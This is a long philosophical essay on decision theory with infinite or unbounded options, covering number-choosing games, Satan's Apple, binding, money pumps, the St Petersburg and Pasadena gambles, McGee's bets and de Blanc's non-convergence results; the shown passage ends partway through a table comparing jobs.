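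*The Number Choosing Game*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2016, reaches the more modest conclusion that no player is perfectly rational, but a player who names 2 is more rational than one who names 1. It claims only that logic alone doesn't guarantee that a perfectly rational agent exists. The follow-up, *Consequences of the Non-Existence of Perfect Theoretical Rationality*, argues that anyone who assumes such an agent should first prove that the problem has a best option. This is correct if perfect rationality means maximising utility, and economists already meet the requirement when they assume continuous utility and a compact set of options, which together guarantee a best option.

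### Any number that is good enough

The alternative is to drop the claim that knowingly choosing a worse option is always irrational. Meacham adopts a rule that does this, partly for convenience. If some act maximises expected utility, the agent must perform such an act. If none does, but utility has an upper bound, the agent may perform any act whose expected utility is within 1/10ⁿ of the least upper bound, for some large n. If utility has no upper bound, the agent may perform any act worth at least 10ⁿ units. With n = 6, the rule permits any number from 99.999999 upwards in the below-100 game and any number from a million upwards in the unbounded game.

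The rule works much better in the below-100 game. The threshold is arbitrary there too, but a player who meets it can't miss out on more than a millionth of a unit. In the unbounded game, a player who stops at a million gives up a billion, a trillion and so on, and gets nothing in return.

In the unbounded game, whether an option meets the threshold also depends on the units we choose. A utility function is unique only up to scale and zero point, so we can measure the same preferences in units a thousand times larger. Naming a million is then worth 1,000 units and no longer meets the threshold. In the below-100 game, we can avoid this by using a share of the range instead of a fixed amount. For example, we can permit any option that falls short of the least upper bound by at most a millionth of the distance between that bound and the worst option. If the lowest number allowed is 0, this permits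 everything from 99.9999 upwards, whatever the scale. We can't set a threshold this way in the unbounded game because it has no least upper bound.

In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) also distinguish bounded from unbounded utility. They imagine that God lets you choose any finite number of years to live. If extra years add less and less utility and the total approaches a bound, "pick a large number" is vague but useful advice. If utility is proportional to the length of your life, even that advice is unavailable unless someone stipulates what counts as large.

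The follow-up essay argues that the permissive answer makes rationality depend strangely on which options are available. Taking 999 is irrational when the only other option is a million, but it may become acceptable when every other number is also available. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because any x the rule permits in the full game would be an irrational choice if the only options were x and x + 1.

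I think a defender can live with this.

When only x and x + 1 are on offer, a player who takes x has passed up an option that nobody could criticise. The full game has no such option, so the two cases differ in a way that matters. But this defence applies equally to someone who names 1 and someone who names a million. In a case from the follow-up essay, players lose a million utility before the game starts. A player who then names 1 ends up 999,999 below zero, and it is hard to call that rational when adding a few more digits would have undone the loss.

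If some permissive rule is right, choosing a worse option is irrational only when a best one exists. Someone who names 99.9999 would then be knowingly taking less than was available without making a mistake.

### Buying and selling the right to play

An agent with a fixed stopping point trades oddly. Suppose it always names 100. It will then refuse to pay more than 100 for the right to play, although it could pay any price and recover the money by naming a larger number. The follow-up essay considers an agent that corrects for this by adding the price to its number. (Prices here are amounts of utility given up, since utility measures what an agent wants and isn't itself a currency.)

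Suppose the agent pays 10 to play and plans to name 110, for a net gain of 100. A trader offers 111 to buy back the right to play, and the agent accepts because 111 is more than 110. The trader then offers to sell the right again for 1,111. The agent pays because it now plans to name 1,211. Its total after playing would be −10 + 111 − 1,111 + 1,211 = 201. The trader has made 1,000 on the two trades and can repeat them, buying for 1,212 and selling for 2,212.

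The agent's planned total rises by 101 with every round, so it profits as long as it eventually plays. It loses only if the trading never ends, in which case it keeps paying and never names a number. Unless that happens, the trades only look like a money pump, which is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with something it likes less than what it had. According to the essay, it might also be rational under a doubling rule to pay to be charged more. An agent that names twice the price it paid makes a net gain equal to the price.

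The example shows that a past payment can sensibly affect a later choice. Usually it shouldn't, because the price of a ticket doesn't change which seat is best. But when no option is best, the agent needs some way to pick a number, and the price it paid is as good a basis as any other.

### More and less rational

Arntzenius and colleagues suggest that in the unbounded case we should stop asking which choice is rational and only rank the choices. Someone who asks God for two years of life acts better than someone who asks for one, and asking for three is better still. This approach needs no threshold and gives plausible comparisons in both number games. It also avoids the dilemma view's worst fault, which was treating 1 and a million alike.

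A player can use the ranking to compare any two numbers, but not to decide when to stop or to judge how serious a shortfall is. One reader of the follow-up essay proposed grading decisions from 1 to 100 and said that a 95 would still be spectacular. That makes sense in the below-100 game, where 95 is 5 short of the least upper bound. In the unbounded game, every number is infinitely far from perfect, as the essay's author replied.

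Another puzzle is what would make someone pick one lifespan over another. Arntzenius and colleagues compare this to Buridan's ass, which stands between two equally attractive bales of hay. A real ass would go to one of them instead of starving, so agents can evidently pick without a reason. The comparison explains how a player could name a number, but unlike the numbers, the bales are equally good, so the ass has nothing to regret afterwards.

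If we can only rank choices, we have to replace the claim that leaving the best path is irrational with the claim that a worse path is less rational than a better one. No point in the ranking separates rational choices from irrational ones.

### The missing costs

Many of the LessWrong commenters rejected the game because saying a long number would take real players time and effort. The author agreed that in our universe there is a best number, which balances the utility gained against the time spent speaking.

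Penalties help less than the commenters assumed. Suppose each digit after the decimal point loses the player 0.001 utility in the below-100 game. Naming 99.99 gives 99.988, naming 99.999 gives 99.996, and naming 99.9999 gives 99.9959. Three nines after the decimal point is best, because a fourth would add 0.0009 and lose 0.001.

The unbounded game still has no best number if the player must pay a fee for each digit. Each extra nine makes the number about ten times as large, so whatever the fee, every further digit is eventually worth paying for. Even with a 10% risk of dying before finishing each digit, and gaining nothing in that case, each extra digit multiplies the expected utility by about nine. A hard limit on the length of the answer would produce a best number, because only finitely many answers fit in, say, a million characters.

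One commenter compared the game to linear programming. A program that solves such problems can report that the solution is unbounded, and the commenter thought a rational agent should do the same and move on. The author replied that the game is the linear programme "maximise x, where x is greater than 0", and that a player who recognises this still has to name a number. Another commenter objected that nobody has to name a number, because the situation isn't real.

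In practice, an unbounded linear programme usually means that someone has left out a constraint, which supports the commenters. The comparison fits the below-100 game less well, because the constraints in a standard linear programme include their boundaries. If such a programme has a solution and its value is bounded, some solution reaches the bound.

Arntzenius and colleagues call banning infinite choices or unbounded utilities a "craven line of retreat", to be used only as a last resort. That seems right for anyone defending the claim that every utility function has a best path. If a best path exists only once we add costs or limits, a utility function alone doesn't guarantee one.

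### A day in Hell for two in Heaven

The player made only one choice. A similar problem can arise when an agent makes many small choices, even if each has a clear best answer.

Arntzenius and colleagues call one such case *Trumped*. Donald arrives in Purgatory, and God offers him a deal. If he spends tomorrow in Hell, he can spend the next two days in Heaven before returning to Purgatory for ever. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. The next evening, God offers him two more days in Heaven if he first spends another day in Hell. Donald accepts for the same reason. God makes the same offer every evening and Donald always accepts, so he spends eternity in Hell.

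Let a day in Heaven be worth 1, a day in Purgatory 0 and a day in Hell −1. If Donald accepts n deals and then stops, he spends n days in Hell and 2n in Heaven, for a total of n. Each extra deal adds 1 to the total, but if he accepts every deal, he gets −1 a day forever. If God makes no further offers once Donald declines, choosing when to stop is the same problem as the unbounded number game, with the added danger that he may never reach Heaven.

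Arntzenius and colleagues say Donald's mistake is judging each deal on its own. What he gets depends on the whole pattern of deals he accepts, so he needs to consider what he will do later. They add that the story has too little detail to determine which deals he should take. For example, he might not know what offers are coming, and God might return with new ones after he has declined.

The same mistake can cost someone money. In their *Rouble Trouble*, a bank offers Donald roubles numbered 1 to 10 if he burns number 1, then ten more if he burns number 2, and so on, with the intervals shrinking so that infinitely many offers fit before one o'clock. He gains nine roubles each time he accepts, but at one o'clock he has none, because he burned each rouble n at the nth offer. In a related story from Barrett and Arntzenius's *An Infinite Decision Puzzle*, an agent who takes the largest profit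 on each of infinitely many transactions ends up worse off than one who always takes the smallest.

### Satan's Apple

Donald could have avoided his mistake by thinking ahead. *Satan's Apple* is harder because Eve does think ahead.

Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take whichever she likes. If she takes finitely many, she suffers no penalty. If she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from the Garden of Eden, though she still gets to eat them. She cares most about staying in the Garden, and after that about eating as much apple as she can. Meacham assigns a value of 1/2 to the first piece, which is half the apple, 1/4 to the second, 1/8 to the third and so on, and −10 to expulsion.

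| Pieces Eve takes | Apple | Expulsion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The first | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The first ten | 0.999 | 0 | 0.999 |
| All except the first | 0.5 | −10 | −9.5 |
| All | 1 | −10 | −9 |

Satan advises Eve to consider one piece at a time, starting with the first. If she takes finitely many others, adding the first won't get her expelled, and she gains 1/2. If she takes infinitely many others, she will be expelled anyway, but she still gains 1/2 from the first. Taking the first piece therefore dominates refusing it, which means that it is better whatever she does about the other pieces. The same is true of every other piece, so Eve takes them all and ends up with −9.

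Suppose first that she must decide about all the pieces at once. Arntzenius and colleagues argue that Satan's reasoning then fails, because each of her options is a set of pieces to take. Taking all of them is worse than taking none, so she can't be required to take all, even though each piece is worth taking whichever others she takes.

The reasoning works for finite choices, which is why it seems sound. Suppose you are choosing an outfit from finitely many clothes, and one pair of green trousers improves any outfit. Some outfit must be best, and any best outfit must include the green trousers, because changing into them would improve an outfit without them. This proof depends on there being a best outfit. Eve has no best set of pieces, because she can improve any finite set by adding a piece, and any infinite set is worse than taking nothing. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2019)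 describes conflicts of this kind, between dominance or maximising rules and other plausible principles, as a common theme of puzzles about infinitely many options or choices.

When Eve decides all at once, she is in much the same position as a player in the below-100 game. Taking the first n pieces gives her 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which approaches 1 without reaching it. With 20 pieces she is less than a millionth short of 1. If she stops there, she refuses infinitely many pieces that would each have made her slightly better off, but calling her irrational for that would be absurd.

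### When Eve decides piece by piece

Now suppose Satan offers the pieces in order, the first after a minute, the second 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so that he has offered them all within two minutes. What Eve should do depends on whether she can bind herself, and on how each choice affects the later ones.

If she can irrevocably commit at the start, she can commit to taking the first million pieces and no others. This puts her back in the position of deciding all at once, where she has many excellent plans but no best one.

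Even if she can't commit herself, one choice may still cause others. If she is confident that taking the first piece would lead her to take them all, and that refusing it would lead her to refuse them all, she should refuse it, since 0 is better than −9. As the philosopher Jamie Dreier pointed out, this influence would have to be extremely reliable. If she had even a one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, independent of the others, she would be certain to take infinitely many.

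In the remaining case, Eve can't bind herself and is always sure that her present choice won't affect her later ones. Arntzenius and colleagues hold that she is then rationally required to take every piece. When Satan offers her a piece, she can treat her later choices as fixed, and whatever they are, she does better by taking it. Planning to stop after a million pieces makes no difference, because when the next piece arrives she is free to abandon the plan, and taking the piece has higher expected utility.

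To make this easier to accept, Arntzenius and colleagues imagine infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles deciding for Eve. Each decides about one piece and cares only about her interests. Adviser 37 knows that his decision doesn't affect the others', so he should give Eve his piece whether they have kept her to finitely many pieces or got her expelled. Every adviser does the right thing, and Eve is expelled. An evidential decision theorist might object that if adviser 37 thinks the others are like him, his refusing is good evidence that they refuse too. Arntzenius and colleagues are causal decision theorists, so they don't count this as a reason to refuse.

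They reject the view that each choice can be rational while the sequence is irrational. People make decisions one at a time, they argue, so a rule that applies only to whole sequences could never move anyone to act. In their example, Fred must say "0" or "1" infinitely many times and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is always indifferent, and he happens to say "0" every time. In their view, if he could have formed an intention at the start that made saying "1" more likely, he was irrational not to form it. Otherwise he did nothing irrational, even though he lost the prize for no benefit.

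Making the best choice at every step can therefore add up to a path that is worse than taking nothing. Eve does far better if she stops after a million pieces than if she never stops, but if every departure from the best choice is irrational, she acts irrationally when she refuses the next piece.

### Meacham's objection

Arntzenius and colleagues don't regard Eve's expulsion as a fault in decision theory. They conclude that rational agents who can't bind themselves are exploited in certain situations because of that inability, not because they are irrational. Meacham draws a general principle from this, which they confirmed to him. If a decision theory gives a counterintuitive result only for agents who can't bind themselves, the result doesn't count against the theory. He calls this the Binding Principle and rejects it.

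He first asks what binding is. It could be strength of will, meaning that an agent always carries out her plans. But a strong-willed Eve who follows standard decision theory would still take every piece, since otherwise she wouldn't be following the theory. Binding helps her only if it is an extra option that takes her straight to the result of some plan. An Eve who can bind herself therefore faces a different decision problem, and doing well in it doesn't justify the theory's advice in the original problem.

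Meacham compares this to giving the man in Damascus a coin that Death can't predict. The coin raises his chance of survival to 50%, but someone without a coin still needs advice. Omniscience would also be useful, but we don't excuse a theory for giving bad advice to people who lack it.

A finite case shows why the excuse of being unable to bind oneself matters. The man is halfway between Damascus and Aleppo, an hour's walk from either. Night falls in five hours, and jackals will eat him if he is still in the desert then. As he walks towards one city, he becomes more confident that Death is waiting there, so causal decision theory tells him to turn round. He spends four hours walking back and forth before settling for the nearer city. He had no way to bind himself at the start, which would have prevented this.

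The Binding Principle also has an awkward consequence for causal decision theorists. In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a box only if she predicts that you will leave behind a second box, which always holds a thousand. Evidential decision theorists take one box and usually get the million, while causal decision theorists take both and usually get the thousand. Causal decision theorists can reply that if both boxes are transparent, their rivals also take both and end up just as poor. But an evidential decision theorist who could bind herself would commit to taking only one box before seeing what they hold, so under the principle her losses don't count against her theory. A causal decision theorist can't make the same defense if the predictor made her prediction before he was born, because no commitment of his can affect it.

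Meacham accepts a weaker principle, that a theory isn't at fault for a bad result that no theory could avoid without binding. But other theories, such as cohesive decision theory, do avoid the bad result here, so the principle doesn't apply. Cohesive decision theory tells agents to use their initial beliefs and utilities to evaluate complete strategies, and then to do whatever a best strategy prescribes. At the outset, taking 100 pieces and stopping is worth almost 1, while taking every piece is worth −9. Eve may therefore refuse piece 101, even if she never made a plan.

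Eve may either refuse or take the 101st piece. There is no best strategy, so the theory has to permit any that is good enough, including those that take 101 or 102 pieces. If she reconsiders at every piece, she could still take them all, because each choice would fit some permitted strategy. Theories by Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen instead require her to stop if she has planned to.

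Meacham's case against the Binding Principle is convincing, but it doesn't weaken the argument for taking each piece. Any theory that requires Eve to refuse piece 101 requires her to give up a tiny gain that she would have kept whatever happened next. That is a mistake if rationality applies to single acts, but if it applies to whole plans, an agent can rationally decline the better option at a given step to stick to a good plan.

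### A money pump for faultless preferences

Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, say these cases share a "discontinuity at infinity". An infinite sequence of choices, each apparently justified by a plausible principle, converges on a limit much worse than the choices leading up to it. Their main example is Satan's Apple. They argue that repeated dominance reasoning puts Eve in much the same position as someone with circular preferences, and that agents like her are vulnerable to a money pump even though their preferences have no obvious defect.

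Meacham's numbers let us build a money pump. Eve starts with a plan to take no pieces. A trader offers to add the first piece to her plan for 1/4, half of what it is worth to her, then the second for 1/8, and so on. Each of these trades leaves her better off, and the fees add up to 1/2. After infinitely many trades, she holds a plan to take the whole apple and be expelled, worth −9. The trader then offers to exchange it for her original plan for a fee of 1. She gains 8 by accepting, but she now has the plan she started with and has paid 1.5 in total.

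Eve's preferences among the plans are transitive. She prefers more pieces to fewer as long as the number is finite, and any finite number to all of them. People often use money pumps to argue that an agent with circular preferences is irrational, because such an agent will pay to end up where it began. Eve does the same without circular preferences. Bartha, Barker and Hájek consider whether binding, or a theory of how beliefs shift during deliberation, could solve the problem. They conclude that if such solutions fail, the examples show that money pump arguments are invalid.

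Bales's *Bad Apples and Broken Ladders* defends causal decision theory against two arguments from bad consequences and sets out what such an argument would need to succeed. Among other things, it would need a standard that some sequence of choices can meet. Eve can't be faulted merely for ending up with less than she could have had, because that is true of every sequence open to her. The better complaint is that she knew from the start that every finite stopping point beats taking the whole apple.

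The pump against Eve also needs infinitely many trades, while an agent with circular preferences can lose money in three. Arntzenius and colleagues make a similar distinction for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. They say that Dutch book arguments have no force in infinite cases, whatever their force in finite ones, because an agent can judge each deal in an infinite package favourable without being committed to accepting the whole package. Someone who relies on money pumps can likewise consider only pumps with finitely many trades, but then has to explain why being exploited is a sign of irrationality in three trades and not in infinitely many.

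## Does every option have an expected utility?

Players of the number games always knew what each option was worth, but some gambles have no such value. Expected utility is a sum with one term for each possible outcome, and if a gamble has infinitely many outcomes, the sum may grow without limit or never settle on a value. An agent that ranks options by expected utility then has no number by which to rank that gamble.

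If an infinite sum has a finite total even when we count every loss as a gain of the same size, then its actual total is the same in whatever order we add the terms. Bounded utility guarantees that this condition holds. For example, if every outcome is worth between −100 and 100, the terms add up to at most 100 even with losses counted as gains, because the probabilities add up to 1. The problems in this section therefore arise only when utility is unbounded.

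### The St Petersburg gamble

Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and if that takes n flips, the player wins 2ⁿ. The chance of this is 1/2ⁿ, so the expected value is

1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite. Yet every possible prize is finite, and the player has a 3/4 chance of winning no more than 4.

Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the problem in 1713, with money prizes. Gabriel Cramér answered in 1728 that people value extra money less the more they have. If utility is the square root of money, for example, the gamble has an expected utility of about 2.41 and is worth the same as a sure 5.83. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains that we can bring the problem back by raising the prizes so that the nth is worth 2ⁿ units of utility. This is possible whenever utility has no upper bound.

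Adding 1 to every prize gives what the philosopher Mark Colyvan calls the Petrograd game. It is better than the original however the coin lands, but its expected utility is also infinite, so a ranking by expected utility can't put it first. Any option that offers some chance of playing also has infinite expected utility. The ranking therefore can't put a 99% chance of a St Petersburg ticket above a 1% chance, although anyone who wants a ticket would prefer the 99% chance.

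Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, argue that we can't give the ticket a new kind of value, larger than every ordinary number. The ticket is worth more than any finite amount n, because it is better than a version that pays nothing unless heads comes within n flips, and that version is worth n. But a sure thing worth more than every finite amount would be better than the ticket, because the ticket always pays a finite amount. Any sure thing is therefore either worse or better than the ticket.

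### A sum that depends on its order

Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced the Pasadena game in 2004. Again someone flips a coin until it lands heads. If that takes an odd number of flips n, the player wins 2ⁿ/n, and if n is even, the player loses 2ⁿ/n. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …,

which converges to the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. Suppose we instead add one gain, then two losses, then the next gain, and so on:

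1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …

If we combine each gain with the loss that follows it, we get 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 and so on. Each term is half the matching term in the first sum, so the total is also half, about 0.35.

We can get any total by adding the terms in a different order. The gains alone add up to infinity, and so do the losses. To reach 345, we add gains until the total passes 345, then losses until it drops below, then gains again, and so on. The terms shrink toward zero, so the total converges to 345.

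Nover and Hájek argue against treating the order of the flips as the right one, because we could write each payoff on a card, drop the cards and pick them up in a different order, and it would still be the same game. A single random draw could also replace the flips, and then the outcomes would have no order in time.

Adding 1 to every payoff in the Pasadena game gives the Altadena game, which is plainly better, but the standard axioms don't require an agent to prefer it. *Complex Expectations* (Hájek and Nover 2008) reports a proof by Terrence Fine that the axioms are consistent with any finite values for the Pasadena, Altadena and St Petersburg games. An agent could therefore satisfy the axioms while valuing Pasadena above the other two.

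Kenny Easwaran proposed valuing the Pasadena game by its average payoff over many plays. If the player fixes a large enough number of plays in advance, this average is almost certain to be close to 0.69. Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, objects that in a modified version of the game, the long-run average can be a very poor measure of what a single play is worth. The objection is persuasive, since someone who plays once doesn't receive the average.

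### McGee's bets

The gambles so far lack a finite, well-defined expected utility. The philosopher Vann McGee built a trap out of bets that each have one. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. You may accept any of the following bets, which Arntzenius and colleagues set out in this form, with payoffs in units of utility.

| Bet | You lose | You gain | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
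| 1 | 1 if tails never comes | 3 if tails first comes on toss 1 | 3/2 = 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 if it first comes on toss 1 | 9 if on toss 2 | −4/2 + 9/4 = 0.25 |
| 3 | 10 if on toss 2 | 21 if on toss 3 | −10/4 + 21/8 = 0.125 |
| 4 | 22 if on toss 3 | 45 if on toss 4 | −22/8 + 45/16 = 0.0625 |

The list of bets continues forever. Each loss is twice the previous one plus 2, and each gain is twice the previous one plus 3. Every bet is favourable, but if you take them all, you lose 1 whatever happens. If tails first comes up on toss 1, you gain 3 on the first bet and lose 4 on the second. If it first comes up on toss 2, you gain 9 and lose 10, and on toss 3 you gain 21 and lose 22. If it never comes up, you lose 1 on the first bet. McGee called this an "airtight Dutch book" and concluded that a rational agent's utility must be bounded.

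The first N bets together have an expected utility of 2 − 1/2ᴺ, which approaches 2 as N grows, yet all of the bets together are worth −1. The difference comes from the last bet. If you take ten bets and tails first comes on toss 10, you gain 3,069 and there is no eleventh bet to cancel it. This has a probability of 1/1,024, so it contributes about 3 to the expected utility. With more bets, the gain on the last one is larger and less likely, and it still contributes about 3. If you take every bet, there is no last bet, so the next bet always cancels the gain.

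Arntzenius and colleagues reply as they did to Satan's Apple. No set of bets is best, so you don't have to take every bet just because each one is favourable. You can take finitely many, which is better than taking none.

Yudkowsky gives the same reply in *Trust in Bayes* (2008), a post about apparent paradoxes in probability theory. He suggests a series of bets that makes the point more clearly: lose 1 or gain 6, lose 6 or gain 20, lose 20 or gain 56, and so on. The losses have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, each gain is half as likely as the loss in the same bet, and otherwise nothing changes. Every bet adds 1 to the expected utility, so deciding how many to take amounts to naming a number.

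Neel Krishnaswami, who had sent Yudkowsky McGee's paper, objected in the comments. He argued that choosing by expected utility is supposed to lead to the best course of action, but this requires the expected utility of a collection of bets to equal the sum of their separate expected utilities. The two may differ when utility is unbounded. In his view, an agent that keeps an unbounded utility function can't also insist that the usual methods of decision theory apply to it. Yudkowsky answered that he could accept an enormous but finite number of McGee's bets and "do pretty well".

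That reply defeats McGee's argument that the agent is committed to a sure loss, but the agent can still be nearly certain to lose. Someone who takes only the first of McGee's bets has an even chance of gaining 3 and practically no chance of losing anything. Someone who takes the first ten has a higher expected utility but a 511/512 chance of losing 1. With a thousand bets, the chance of avoiding that loss is negligible. An agent that follows expected utility therefore still gives up a good chance of a modest gain for a tiny chance of a huge one.

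The reply also doesn't give a ranking for every set of bets. If you take only the odd-numbered bets, the terms in order of the tosses are 1.5, −2.5, 2.625, −2.875 and so on. They alternate in sign and approach 3 in size, so their sum does not converge. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that there is in general no answer to how such a set compares with the others.

### Lin's trip to Long Beach

An agent that loses on McGee's bets has an excuse, because every set of bets it might take is worse than some other set. Russell and Isaacs describe a loss for which the agent lacks that excuse.

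Lin values money linearly and owns a St Petersburg ticket. Someone in Long Beach offers her $100 plus another ticket, which depends on a different coin, in exchange for hers. The tickets are equally good and the ride costs $50, so Lin goes. At the door she learns that the other coin first landed heads on the fourth flip, which makes that ticket worth $16. Her own is still worth more than any finite amount to her, so she refuses the swap and goes home $50 poorer. She would have refused after any other result too, because every possible payout is finite. The trip was certain to leave her worse off than staying at home, and no other plan is sure to beat staying at home.

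If Lin foresees this, she won't go. But suppose the other owner will visit her, tell her what Lin's own ticket pays and offer to swap if she adds $100. Lin will agree, because whatever her ticket pays will be finite. She therefore expects the visit to leave her with a fresh ticket minus $100, and she would rather pay $50 to avoid it. So she pays to avoid free information, even though she could have listened and kept her ticket.

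Russell and Isaacs trace both losses to a principle that Lin violates. If one option is at least as good as another given each possible answer to some question, it should be at least as good overall, even if there are infinitely many answers. Given any result for Lin's ticket, the other ticket is better, and vice versa, but they can't both be better overall.

The statistician Leonard Savage made the version with finitely many answers central to expected utility theory. Russell and Isaacs argue that the infinite version has the same support, because new information can lead an agent that violates either version into a plan that is sure to turn out worse than another. Arntzenius and colleagues could reply that each of Lin's choices is rational when she makes it. But Russell and Isaacs point out that this defence works equally well for someone who violates Savage's version. Anyone who defends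 expected utility by arguing that violators can be led into such plans therefore has a reason to reject Lin's preferences too.

### A gamble in every option

Nobody is likely to offer Lin a St Petersburg ticket. An agent's uncertainty about the world can cause the same trouble, however, as de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved. In his model the agent chooses an input, an unknown function turns it into an output, and the agent cares about the output. He makes three assumptions:

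1. The agent gives some positive probability to every computable function that fits the finitely many results it has seen.
2. These probabilities have a computable floor. Some algorithm takes the number of any program and returns a positive number, and if the program computes one of these functions, the function's probability is at least that large.
3. The agent's utility is unbounded, and at least as large in size as some unbounded computable function.

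The conclusion is that the expected utility of every input the agent hasn't yet tried fails to converge.

The proof works because short programs can produce enormous numbers. Suppose we number all the programs and pick an untried input. Let B(j) be the largest output that any program up to number j gives for that input, ignoring programs that never finish. No computable function F can stay above B. If one did, we could write a program that works out its own number m and outputs F(m). But then B(m) would be at least F(m), which is a contradiction. A slightly longer version of this argument shows that B exceeds every computable function infinitely often.

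For each j, we use the program that produced B(j) to build a hypothesis about the world. The hypothesis matches everything the agent has seen, but for new inputs it predicts an outcome whose utility is at least B(j) in size. The construction is mechanical, so for any program we can compute a lower bound on the probability of the hypothesis built from it. We can't compute which program produced B(j), but it is one of the programs up to number j. We therefore divide 1 by the lower bound for each of those programs and call the largest result q(j). This is a computable function of j, so B(j) exceeds it for infinitely many j. For each such j, probability times utility is at least 1 in size, and a sum with infinitely many terms of that size can't converge.

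De Blanc's second paper, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), extends the result to policies for agents that act forever and care about the sequence of their perceptions. If utility is unbounded above in a way that an algorithm can detect, every policy has an infinite or undefined expected utility. If it is also unbounded below, every policy's expected utility is undefined. This applies to AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learning agent, if it has such a utility function. The agent then can't use expected utility to compare any two policies, whereas a player of the number game can still tell that 1,000 is better than 10.

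The result depends on all the assumptions, and de Blanc lists ways to avoid it by changing them. The agent could care about something other than its perceptions, though expected utilities might diverge then too. It could consider fewer hypotheses. It could have an uncomputable utility function, and some of these functions are unbounded but still give finite expected utilities. He says bounding utility may be the simplest change.

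Another way to avoid the problem is to assign hypotheses lower probabilities the more utility they would yield. If the penalty is steep enough, the sum converges, and the theorem implies that the probabilities no longer have a computable lower bound. But the agent would then doubt a hypothesis partly because of what it wants, and it's hard to see why caring about something should make it less likely to exist.

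### The price of a bound

The standard axioms require bounded utility only if lotteries can have infinitely many outcomes. An agent with unbounded utility could then be offered a St Petersburg ticket, which has infinite expected utility. Any chance of the ticket, however small, would be better than any finite prize, which violates continuity. If every lottery has finitely many outcomes, no option has infinite value, and an agent can satisfy the axioms with unbounded utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the axioms already require bounded utility because continuity rules out options of infinite value, but this argument needs the assumption that lotteries can have infinitely many outcomes.

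In *Utility need not be bounded*, a LessWrong writer proposes axioms weaker than Savage's that permit unbounded utility. Whether utility must be bounded therefore depends on which axioms we accept, and we need some other reason to choose between them.

Arntzenius and colleagues give an example in favour of unbounded utility. For any chance p above zero, Methuselah would give up a sure dollar for a chance p of living some large enough number of extra years. Those years must be worth more than 1/p times as much to him as the dollar, and 1/p grows without limit as p shrinks, so his utility has no upper bound. His preferences seem perfectly coherent.

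A bound also leads to extreme caution when the stakes are very large. Suppose n more years of happy life have a utility of n/(n + 100), which never reaches 1. A million years is then worth about 0.9999. An agent offered a certain million years, or a 99.9% chance of a longer life, will refuse the gamble however long that life is, because the gamble is worth less than 0.999. An agent whose utility is the number of years takes extreme risks instead. It gives up the million years for a one-in-a-trillion chance of 10¹⁹ years, because that gamble has an expected utility of ten million.

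The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue that it's hard to avoid having either timid or reckless preferences. Suppose an agent will always accept a slightly lower chance of success if the prize grows enough. A long chain of such swaps leads from a guaranteed million years of life to a minuscule chance of something enormous. If the agent's preferences are transitive, it must prefer the end of the chain to the start, which is reckless. An agent is timid if, at some step, no prize is large enough to make it accept the swap. Agents with bounded utility are timid, and anyone who adopts bounded utility to avoid McGee's bets has to accept that.

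Even then a best path may not exist, as the EverBetter Wine showed. Yudkowsky used a similar example against McGee's conclusion, and Krishnaswami accepted that an agent with an endless future also needs something like discounting. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives another such example for a version of AIXI that can have many different utility functions. It guarantees an optimal policy by requiring the utility function to be continuous.

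### Ignoring small chances, or leaving gaps

An agent could keep an unbounded utility function and ignore very unlikely outcomes. In 1777 the Comte de Buffon set the threshold at 1 in 10,000, reasoning that a healthy man of 56 has about that chance of dying within the next day and doesn't worry about it. In the St Petersburg gamble, this leaves only the first 13 prizes, so the gamble is worth about 13. But the threshold can't be the same for every gamble. A shuffled deck of 52 cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, all of them far less likely than 1 in 10,000, and one of them is certain to occur.

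Nicholas Smith defends a version in which agents may ignore any chance below a threshold that varies from case to case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this permission isn't enough, because an agent who doesn't ignore small chances could still pay a fortune for a St Petersburg ticket without breaking Smith's rule.

Colyvan suggests comparing two gambles directly, by taking the difference between their payoffs in each possible case, weighting it by the probability of that case, and adding up the results. Petrograd's payoff is 1 higher than St Petersburg's in every case, so the sum is 1 in Petrograd's favor. Altadena beats Pasadena by the same amount.

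The method can't compare every pair of options. Suppose one game gives a St Petersburg ticket as a bonus if the first heads comes on the second flip, and another gives it if the first heads comes on the third. The first game is better because the bonus is twice as likely, but the calculation requires subtracting infinity from infinity. Lin's two tickets can't be compared this way either, because the total gains and total losses from swapping one for the other are both infinite.

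An agent could accept these gaps and leave some gambles unranked. This weakens the case against Lin, because Russell and Isaacs assume that an agent can rank any two options. If she has no preference between her ticket and the other one with $50 added, she need not go to Long Beach. But she then has to deny that two tickets with the same prizes and the same odds are equally good, since if they were, the extra $50 would make the other ticket better. An agent with gaps may also have no optimal option, meaning one that is at least as good as every other. It may still have a maximal option, meaning one to which it prefers no other.

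## Must a rational agent be able to rank every pair of options?

An agent's preferences can have gaps even when no infinite gambles are involved. Suppose someone choosing between three jobs cares only about the pay and how interesting the work is, and scores each job on both.

| Job | Pay | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 |
| A− | 8 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 8 |

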